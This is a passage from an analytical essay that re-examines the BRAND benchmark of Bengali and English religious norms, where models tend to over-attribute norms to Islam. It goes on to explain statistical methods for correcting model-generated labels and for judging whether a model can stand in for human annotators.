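The same method reproduces the other models' printed accuracies to within rounding, or very nearly, so the error is probably in the summary row rather than the detailed table. Hossain and colleagues single out Gemini's fall in accuracy on Hindu norms, from 83.6% in Bengali to 70.8% in English, but there is no fall in the recalculated figures.

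All five models are more accurate in English than in Bengali on this test. Across the four religions combined, accuracy ranges from 64% to 80% in Bengali and from 78% to 85% in English. Every model is also more accurate in English on both Christianity and Buddhism. Always answering "Hinduism", the religion with the largest number of specific norms, would score 31%.

#### How often "Islam" is the wrong answer

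A model that outputs "Islam" very often can easily reach near-perfect accuracy on Islamic norms. Hossain and colleagues report how often the wrong answer was "Islam" among the errors on each religion, so those answers can be counted. Their figures are most complete for Mistral in Bengali.

| Religion of the norm | Norms | Mistral's errors | Share of errors naming Islam | Wrong "Islam" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
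| Hinduism | 514 | 214 | 96.3% | 206 |
| Christianity | 400 | 222 | 85.5% | 190 |
| Buddhism | 272 | 146 | 67.3% | 98 |

Mistral also named Islam correctly 449 times, bringing its total number of "Islam" answers to 943. It gave this answer for 57% of the norms, although only 28% were Islamic. Its precision for "Islam" in Bengali, the share of those answers that were correct, was therefore 48%. Precision was about 52% for Gemma, between 59% and 64% for Llama, and between 68% and 72% for Gemini. The last two are ranges because the published error shares for Buddhism are incomplete.

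This is the strongest evidence of bias in BRAND. It is based on hundreds of errors and holds for models from different companies. A Hindu or Christian who described a practice of their own faith in Bengali would quite often be told that it was Islamic.

The cause is less certain. Most people in Bangladesh are Muslim and very few are Christian, so "Islam" is a sensible guess for an ambiguous norm written in Bengali. BRAND has a similar number of norms for each of its four religions, so a model that guesses religions in proportion to their share of Bengali society will do badly on it. Such guesses are still a problem for people from religious minorities, whose norms can be attributed to the majority religion.

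Vocabulary could also contribute. Bengali Muslims and Hindus use different words for some everyday things, such as water (*pani* and *jol*). *Exploring Bengali Religious Dialect Biases in Large Language Models with Evaluation Perspectives* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) treats these religious dialects as a source of bias in their own right. If BRAND describes a Hindu practice in words more common among Muslims, the wording points a model toward Islam. Rewriting a sample of the norms in both vocabularies would show how much this matters.

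The religion prompt also includes the reference label. For "eating beef", the label determines whether Hinduism is a plausible answer, but over the whole dataset it is a weaker clue. Someone who knew only the label and BRAND's proportions could score 36%, or (348 + 154 + 92)/1,640, by guessing Islam for expected, Christianity for normal and Hinduism for taboo. Users who want to know where a custom comes from seldom know the correct label, so the test is somewhat easier than real use when the label is right, and misleading when it is wrong.

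### Norms that several religions share

Hossain and colleagues treat general norms, such as honesty, as neutral. They expect an unbiased model to label these norms as general, and if it names a religion instead, they take that choice as a sign of preference. They report, for example, that Gemini named Islam in 57.14% of its errors in Bengali.

Gemini's accuracy in Bengali was 99.11%, or about seven errors on 777 norms. The published error shares of 57.14%, 28.57% and 14.29% are exactly 4, 2 and 1 out of 7, so the "bias" consists of four norms. Qwen's Bengali results also include a share of 57.14%, but it represents 172 norms out of 301.

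The same method recovers the counts for every model, because only certain whole numbers produce the shares. These counts cover the errors for which a model named a religion.

| Model | Errors, Bengali | Named Islam | Errors, English | Named Islam | Named Christianity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 172 | 131 | 28 | 12 | 8 |
| Mistral | 24 | 11 | 72 | 31 | 28 |
| Gemma | 93 | 83 | 276 | 32 | 200 |
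| Qwen | 301 | 172 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini | 7 | 4 | 18 | 5 | 7 |

Llama, Gemma and Qwen clearly over-attribute shared norms to Islam in Bengali. The evidence is much weaker for Mistral and almost absent for Gemini.

Gemma, the smallest model, accounts for almost all of the shift toward Christianity that Hossain and colleagues describe for English. It made 200 of the 253 attributions to Christianity, while the other four models together named Islam 58 times and Christianity 53 times. Llama and Qwen recognised general norms more accurately in English, but Mistral, Gemma and Gemini did worse, contrary to Hossain and colleagues' statement that all the models did better.

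#### Percentages of very small numbers

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, explain how to put error margins on such figures. The textbook margin for a share p out of n cases uses √(p(1 − p)/n), which works with thousands of cases but gives margins that are too narrow when n is small. At 0% or 100% the margin even shrinks to nothing. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

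(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Four of Gemini's seven errors named Islam, a share with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 84%. If each error were equally likely to name any of the four religions, at least four of seven would name Islam about 7% of the time.

The formula also accounts for what Hossain and colleagues call a paradox. Mistral and Gemini, the most accurate models on general norms in Bengali, never attributed one to Buddhism. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the models are accurate because they absorbed the bias of their training data and learned to exclude Buddhism. Gemini attributed only seven general norms to any religion, so its zero for Buddhism is compatible with a true rate as high as 35%. Mistral's zero out of 24 is better evidence of neglect, as is Qwen's zero out of 24 in English, because an even split among four religions would produce a zero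 only about once in a thousand tries. But neither result shows that bias made the models accurate. In Bengali, Mistral and Gemini together attributed 15 general norms to Islam, while Qwen alone attributed 172.

The religion prompt results also involve small numbers, with only 27 taboo norms specific to Buddhism. Qwen named the religion correctly for 4 of them in Bengali and 13 in English, which gives Wilson intervals of 6% to 32% and 31% to 66%. All five models did better in English on these norms, so the improvement is believable, but its size is uncertain.

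#### A test that one word can pass

Hossain and colleagues tested the scope prompt only on general norms. A program that always answered "general" would therefore score 100%, so Gemini's 99.11% may mean only that it nearly always gives that answer.

Testing whether a model can tell general norms from specific ones requires running the prompt on both. Suppose one model answers "general" for 99% of the general norms and 95% of the specific ones, while another does so for 80% and 20%. The first scores higher on BRAND, but the second is much better at telling the two groups apart. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence of whether a model understands which norms religions share. The counts of norms wrongly attributed to Islam are still useful because they record actual mistakes.

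### Stricter in English, more lenient in Bengali

It is difficult to decide which label is stricter. The Bengali half of this claim, that the wrong labels are mostly "normal", also conflicts with Hossain and colleagues' other figures.

Llama's most common wrong label is "expected" in both languages. Its error counts in Bengali can be estimated from the published shares. It mislabels about 380 normal norms, at least 314 of them (82.6%) as "expected". It also mislabels about 160 expected norms, 125 as "taboo" and 35 as "normal", and about 48 taboo norms, 31 as "expected" and 17 as "normal". Of these roughly 588 wrong labels, at least 345 (59%) are "expected" and about 52 (9%) are "normal".

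Gemma's Bengali figures are even stranger. It labels at most 2.1% of the truly normal norms "normal", yet Hossain and colleagues report that its errors on expected norms lean strongly toward "normal". If that means more than half of those errors, Gemma labels at least 15% of expected norms "normal", at least seven times the rate for norms that are normal. A mistake in the table or the chart is a more likely explanation than a model that behaves this way.

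The Mistral and Qwen scores support a weaker form of the claim. Both models score much higher on "normal" and much lower on "expected" in Bengali than in English, so they probably use the middle label more often in Bengali. Gemini's Bengali scores are similar, but there are no English scores to compare them with.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) also found that language can shift moral judgments. It compared acceptability ratings in nine languages. In scenarios about a predatory state and about betrayal within an organisation, Hindi and Bengali prompts produced markedly more permissive ratings than Danish and Japanese prompts. Ratings differed most between languages when the scenario only implied the institutions involved, and much less when it described them explicitly. These results point in the same general direction as BRAND's, although corruption is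 very different from religious observance.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models judged people's conduct more leniently in Chinese than in English, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.1 to 10.6 percentage points. The paper notes that such a comparison changes both the language of the story and the language in which the model reasons, so it also combines a story in one language with reasoning in the other. BRAND has the same problem and could use a similar test. Pairing Bengali norms with English instructions, and English norms with Bengali instructions, would show whether the shift comes from how a model understands the norm or from the Bengali names and definitions of the labels.

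### Newer models

All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. They range from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, so differences between companies are mixed up with differences in size. There seems to be no later version of BRAND, no published reply and no test of a 2026 model. Current models may well name religions more accurately. Their label scores are harder to predict, because the line between "expected" and "normal" is partly a convention, which a model would not learn by knowing more about religion.

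The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different task. Israelsen and colleagues told 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions. GPT-5.4 then rated how encouraging each reply was on a seven-point scale. Every religion appears both as the one to leave and as the one to join, in otherwise identical wording, so the design avoids BRAND's problem of comparing different norms.

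Every model treated some religions differently from others. On average, the models were most favourable to Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least favourable to atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The study divided Islam into Sunni and Shiite, and neither was among the general favourites. Israelsen and colleagues don't call the differences bias, since some religions do not seek converts and a model may have good reason to mention that. GPT-5.4 rated the replies and was also one of the models being rated, though its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

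These results do not contradict BRAND's, because a model can attribute too many Bengali norms to Islam without encouraging anyone to convert to Islam. But they do rule out reading BRAND as evidence that language models in general favour Islam.

The advantage of English may not carry over to newer models either. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared estimates by GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of 90 societies. In a test on 16 of those societies, prompts in the local language produced slightly more accurate estimates than English prompts. The models still understated the differences between societies, by more than half under English prompts. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. BRAND's prompt also names no country,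 so a newer model asked about Christianity might describe American Christians.

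## When a model's labels can stand in for human ones

Researchers can also use a model's labels as data. Suppose a sociologist has collected 50,000 norms from one religion's sermons and advice columns and wants to know what share are expected, normal and taboo. If three people each labeled every norm, at an assumed 20 seconds per label and $30 an hour, the work would take about 830 hours in total and cost $25,000. A model would cost far less and would not tire, and at temperature 0 it would label the last norm much as it labeled the first.

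*Large Language Model Hacking* reviews 93 papers on using language models to label text in social science. Of these, 85 recommend the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 do not address how to validate the labels.

### How labelling errors distort the totals

Here is an invented example for 1,000 norms, with error rates similar to those of BRAND's models in English. Counts are rounded.

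| True label | Norms | Model: expected | Model: normal | Model: taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 600 | 528 (88%) | 18 (3%) | 54 (9%) |
| Normal | 240 | 206 (86%) | 19 (8%) | 14 (6%) |
| Taboo | 160 | 16 (10%) | 3 (2%) | 141 (88%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 40 | 209 |

The model gets 69% of the labels right, but its totals are badly wrong. It labels 40 norms as normal instead of 240, and 96% as expected or taboo instead of 76%, which makes the religion look far more rule-bound than it is. Labelling all 50,000 norms would still give a "normal" share of about 4%, because the errors mostly run in one direction and do not cancel out.

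Labelling errors can also hide differences between religions. Among BRAND's religion-specific norms, 12% of those for Islam and 39% of those for Christianity are normal. A model with the error rates above would label 3.5% and 4.8% "normal". The gap would shrink from 27 percentage points to 1.3, which is too small to distinguish from chance with about 400 norms per religion.

### Inverting the confusion table

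If the error rates are known, one can work backwards from the model's totals to the true ones. With only two classes, taboo and not taboo, the formula is

true share = (q − f) / (s − f)

where q is the share of all norms that the model labels "taboo", s is the share of taboo norms it labels "taboo", and f is the share of other norms it labels "taboo". In the example, f is (54 + 14)/840, or 0.081, so the true share is (0.209 − 0.081)/(0.88 − 0.081) = 0.16, which is correct.

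With three labels, let p<sub>j</sub> be the true share of label j and m<sub>jk</sub> the rate at which the model gives label k to norms whose true label is j. The model's share of label k is then

q<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> m<sub>jk</sub>

This gives three equations with three unknowns. Solving them amounts to inverting the confusion table. For "normal", the solution is

p<sub>normal</sub> = 19.53 q<sub>normal</sub> − 0.628 q<sub>expected</sub> − 0.372 q<sub>taboo</sub>

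Substituting the model's shares gives 0.789 − 0.471 − 0.078 = 0.24, which is again correct. But the multiplier of 19.53 makes the method fragile. It is so large because the model labels expected and normal norms almost alike, marking 88% of the expected norms and 86% of the normal ones as "expected". If it labelled them exactly alike, the equations would have no unique solution.

Researchers have to estimate the error rates from norms that people have labelled. In a random sample of 500 norms, people would label about 300 "expected", and the model would label about nine of those "normal". If by chance it labelled 12 of them "normal", the estimated error rate would be 4% rather than 3%, and the corrected share of normal norms would fall from 24% to 9%. The standard error of that corrected share is roughly 18 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the taboo share, which uses the two-class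 formula.

Inversion is most useful when the checked norms have a different mix of labels from the collection, as can happen when a researcher takes the error rates from a benchmark. It then relies on the model making the same kinds of error on both sets of norms. Error rates measured on Hindu norms might not hold for Buddhist ones.

### Adding the difference found in a human sample

A random sample from the collection itself allows a simpler correction. People label the sample, and the researcher adds the average difference between the human and model labels to the model's total:

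corrected share = model's share in the collection + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose people label 120 of 500 sampled norms "normal" and the model labels 20 of them "normal". The difference is 24% − 4% = 20 percentage points. If the model also labels 4% of the whole collection "normal", adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

This is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version, with a weight λ that controls how much the model counts:

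θ = λG + (H − λG<sub>s</sub>)

Here G is the model's share among the norms people did not label, and H and G<sub>s</sub> are the human and model shares in the sample. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is biased, because the same bias appears in G and G<sub>s</sub> and cancels out on average.

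Being unbiased does not make the estimate precise. Using the human labels alone, the standard error for "normal" is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 500) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

For the simple correction, what matters is how much the human-minus-model difference varies. It is +1 for the 22.1% of norms that only people label "normal", −1 for the 2.1% that only the model does, and 0 for the rest. The variance is therefore 0.221 + 0.021 − 0.2² = 0.202, and the standard error is

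√(0.202 / 500) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points

Adding the 50,000 model labels has made the estimate slightly worse than using the human labels alone. Choosing the best λ prevents this. The estimate's variance is then (1 − r²) times what it would be with the human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the human and model labels, so n human labels combined with the model labels give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) human labels alone. The table shows the results for all three labels, with standard errors in percentage points.

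| Label | r | Human labels alone | Simple correction | Best λ | What 500 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.37 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 578 |
| Normal | 0.11 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 506 |
| Taboo | 0.72 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1,038 |

The model's labels add as much information as six more human labels would for "normal", but they more than double the effective size of the human sample for "taboo". The same model can therefore be worth using for one question and of little use for another. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning how many human labels to collect, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the model's predictions are uninformative.

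Tests on real data show the same limit. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined 100 to 500 human choices between two options with 1,000 or 2,000 choices made by a model. The model's preferences were only weakly correlated with people's, and the tuned correction improved the estimate slightly. Results were better with a method that first identified the comparisons on which the model tended to match people.

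Researchers could also use the model's probabilities, which a one-word label leaves out. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares full probabilities with single labels in this kind of correction. The probabilities can help even if they are poorly calibrated, as long as they vary with the human labels.

#### Comparing groups

*Design-based supervised learning*, from Egami and colleagues, extends the idea to regressions, such as whether norms for women are more often taboo than norms for men. It gives every norm an adjusted value:

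adjusted value = g + (R/π)(h − g)

Here g is 1 if the model chooses the label in question and 0 otherwise, and h is the same for the human. R is 1 if a person labelled the norm and 0 if not, and π is the norm's chance of entering the human sample. With 500 norms sampled out of 50,000, π is 1/100. If the model labels a sampled norm "expected" and a person labels it "normal", its adjusted value for "normal" is 0 + 100 × (1 − 0) = 100. The difference is multiplied by 100 because the sampled norm represents about 100 norms, most of which no person checked. The researcher then uses the adjusted values in the regression.

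People can check a larger share of some norms than others, such as norms about the religion's women if those are scarce. But the researcher must know each norm's chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero. Checking only the norms that look doubtful, or only the easy ones, makes the method invalid.

#### What the corrections leave wrong

Both corrections fix the totals but not the individual labels. The sociologist learns that 24% of the norms are "normal" but not which ones, and 27.5% of the norms the model labelled "expected" are in fact "normal". Someone building an answer key, or a chatbot that looks up norms one at a time, needs correct individual labels.

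The corrections also treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose the people who label the sample wrongly call one in five normal norms "expected" and make no other mistakes. Their labels would put the share of normal norms at 19.2% instead of the true 24%, and the corrected estimate would approach 19.2% however many norms they labeled. A better model would only narrow the margin of error around 19.2%.

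The worst case is a sample in which people only reviewed the model's draft labels. If they approve nearly all of them, the human labels will barely differ from the model's, and the correction will seem to confirm that only 4% of the norms are normal.

It also matters who labels the sample. If the question is what Hindus in West Bengal consider taboo, using labels from people in Delhi will shift the estimate towards the norms of a different group.

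### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Researchers can test whether a model's labels are good enough to use directly, instead of correcting them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person's labels and the model's with those of the remaining annotators.

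For each item, the test scores the model and the removed person by the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. If the model and the other two annotators label a norm "taboo" and the removed person labels it "normal", the model scores higher. Many items are ties. The test then compares how often each does at least as well as the other, so a tie counts for both.

Calderon and colleagues give the model an allowance, ε, because it is cheaper than human annotators. They set ε at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model beats an annotator if its rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus ε. It passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple tests.

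Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on eight of them, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised this to nine. GPT-4o beat nine of ten annotators at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but no model passed when comparing two chatbot conversations.

Whether a model passes depends on how well people do the same task. In one dataset, annotators sorted word pairs into 16 kinds of relationship and agreed with each other only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed even though it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a variant for datasets in which different people label different items, therefore recommends reporting human agreement alongside the test result. It also warns that such a test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

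A further problem for norm labels is that the model in the invented example could pass even though it labels only 8% of normal norms correctly. The calculation below assumes three annotators who are unanimous as often as ISN's annotators appear to have been, on 58% of expected norms, 38% of normal ones and 76% of taboo ones. It assumes that on the rest, one annotator dissents by choosing the neighbouring label ("expected" if the majority label is "normal"), and that the model's errors are unrelated to who dissents.

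| Majority label | Removed person closer | Model closer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| Normal | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| Taboo | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| All norms | 16.4% | 8.9% |

Overall, the person has an advantage of 7.5 percentage points, which is below all three allowances, so the model would pass given enough items. With experts as annotators, about 150 items would usually be enough. The model's failure on "normal" does not show in the average because 76% of the norms have other labels and people disagree so much on that label.

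Running the test separately on norms in the "normal" category would reveal the fault, because the person outperforms the model there by about 36 points. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of the test for imbalanced labels. Anyone estimating the share of each label should check performance on each one, whatever the overall result.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

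The evidence that labelling errors lead to wrong findings comes mainly from *Large Language Model Hacking*. The paper uses the term in its title for any choice of model, prompt or setting that produces a false conclusion, deliberately or by accident. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with each set of model labels. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they produced a statistically significant difference where the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. These are some of the results, in per cent.

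| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random choice | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The overall risk gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. Random labels rarely create a false difference, whereas GPT-4o's labels do so about a quarter of the time. Random errors affect both groups equally, but a model's errors depend on a text's wording, which may differ between the groups.

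High accuracy did not remove the risk of wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 96% but still led to wrong conclusions for 16% of the hypotheses. The risk was also no lower on tasks where people agreed more.

Someone who picked the model and prompt after seeing the results could get almost any answer. At least one combination produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and at least one hid the difference for 98.1% of those where they showed one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered these figures to 69.7% and 68.1%. The type of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that the team could account for. Selection can still distort the results when no type of prompt is much riskier than another on average, because a person choosing among about a hundred combinations needs only one that gives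 the desired result.

In the team's tests, false differences appeared about 10% of the time with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 38% when human and model labels were mixed without a correction. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also reduced false differences, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real ones than the uncorrected mixture did. This fits the calculation for "normal" norms. When a model's labels are only weakly related to people's, a corrected estimate is little better than one from the small human sample alone, which misses small differences.

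These risks are probably overstated for a researcher who cares about the size of a difference. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, the study counts this as a missed difference, although the two results are nearly the same. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, but better models would not solve the problem in norm labelling if they still distinguished "expected" from "normal" differently from people.

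### Predicting a group's average judgement

The best case for model labels comes from a different kind of question, in which models estimate how appropriate people, on average, rate a behaviour in a given situation. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

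| Model | Average error, in points | People it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than any of the 555 people. But the comparison favours the models, because the models were predicting the average while the people were giving their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge whether something is appropriate are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is.

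A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed that difference by having 320 people and six models estimate the average American rating for the same scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong even when asked for a population average.

So a model is a better source for the average American view of everyday behaviour than one typical American is. This is useful to a researcher who could otherwise afford only one annotator. It is less helpful for labelling norms as expected, normal or taboo, because a scale of appropriateness doesn't separate what people permit from what they expect. For example, drinking water in one's own room is presumably very appropriate, but nobody requires it.

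The result also doesn't carry over to differences between societies, which are more relevant to comparing religions. The four models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* understated those differences and were poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. Across 150 scenarios, their average correlation with the survey was 0.23 to 0.33, when sampling error in the survey would have allowed about 0.90. GPT-5 did much better on kissing (0.62) than on talking (0.07). None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, two mainly Muslim societies surveyed with the same Arabic questionnaire. The survey relied on convenience samples, mostly students, but restricting the comparison to students barely changed GPT-5's results.

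*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness for moral values, using survey data from 90,802 people in 48 nations. Models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped the values of other societies, especially in the Middle East. Good results in the United States are therefore not a good reason to skip human labels for Muslims in Bangladesh.

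### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

A researcher without human labels can run several models and trust the labels they agree on. This works when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time.

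Majority voting lowers accuracy on a label that most models get wrong. If three models each recognise 8% of normal norms, with independent errors, a majority will recognise only 0.08³ + 3 × 0.08² × 0.92, or 1.8%. A vote among BRAND's models in English would probably fail in the same way, because they all label most normal norms "expected".

Agreement between models is strong evidence only for labels that they seldom give by mistake, and only if their errors are independent. In the invented example, a norm that one model labels "expected" has a 70% chance of being expected. If three such models with independent errors all choose "expected", the chance rises only to 73%, because they would agree on that label almost as often for a norm that is really "normal" (0.86³, or 64%) as for one that is really "expected" (0.88³, or 68%). For "taboo", three matching labels raise the chance from 67% to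 more than 99%.

Strimling and colleagues found that the errors of their four models were correlated, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.60. All four overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the cinema and underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble there. Three of them rated reading in church much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because only the people's ratings took hymns and scripture into account.

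Similar training text probably causes some shared errors, and it can also make models' labels reflect the same point of view. Nine of the 11 models in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and all 11 were closest to annotators who had never married and to those without children. If such models agree about a norm on marriage or raising children, their agreement may reflect the view of young single people.

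Voting can still help with clearer categories. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which labelled harmful posts about American elections, found that a majority vote of three models generally matched the human consensus better than single models, particularly when the models came from different companies. Voting worked well for clearly defined categories but less well for subjective ones such as satire, which the distinction between "expected" and "normal" more closely resembles.

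In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, averaging people's estimates improved them a great deal because individuals erred in different directions, while averaging several models' estimates helped little. Combining people with models substantially outperformed either alone. A researcher with a fixed budget would therefore usually learn more by paying for another human annotator than by running a fourth model.
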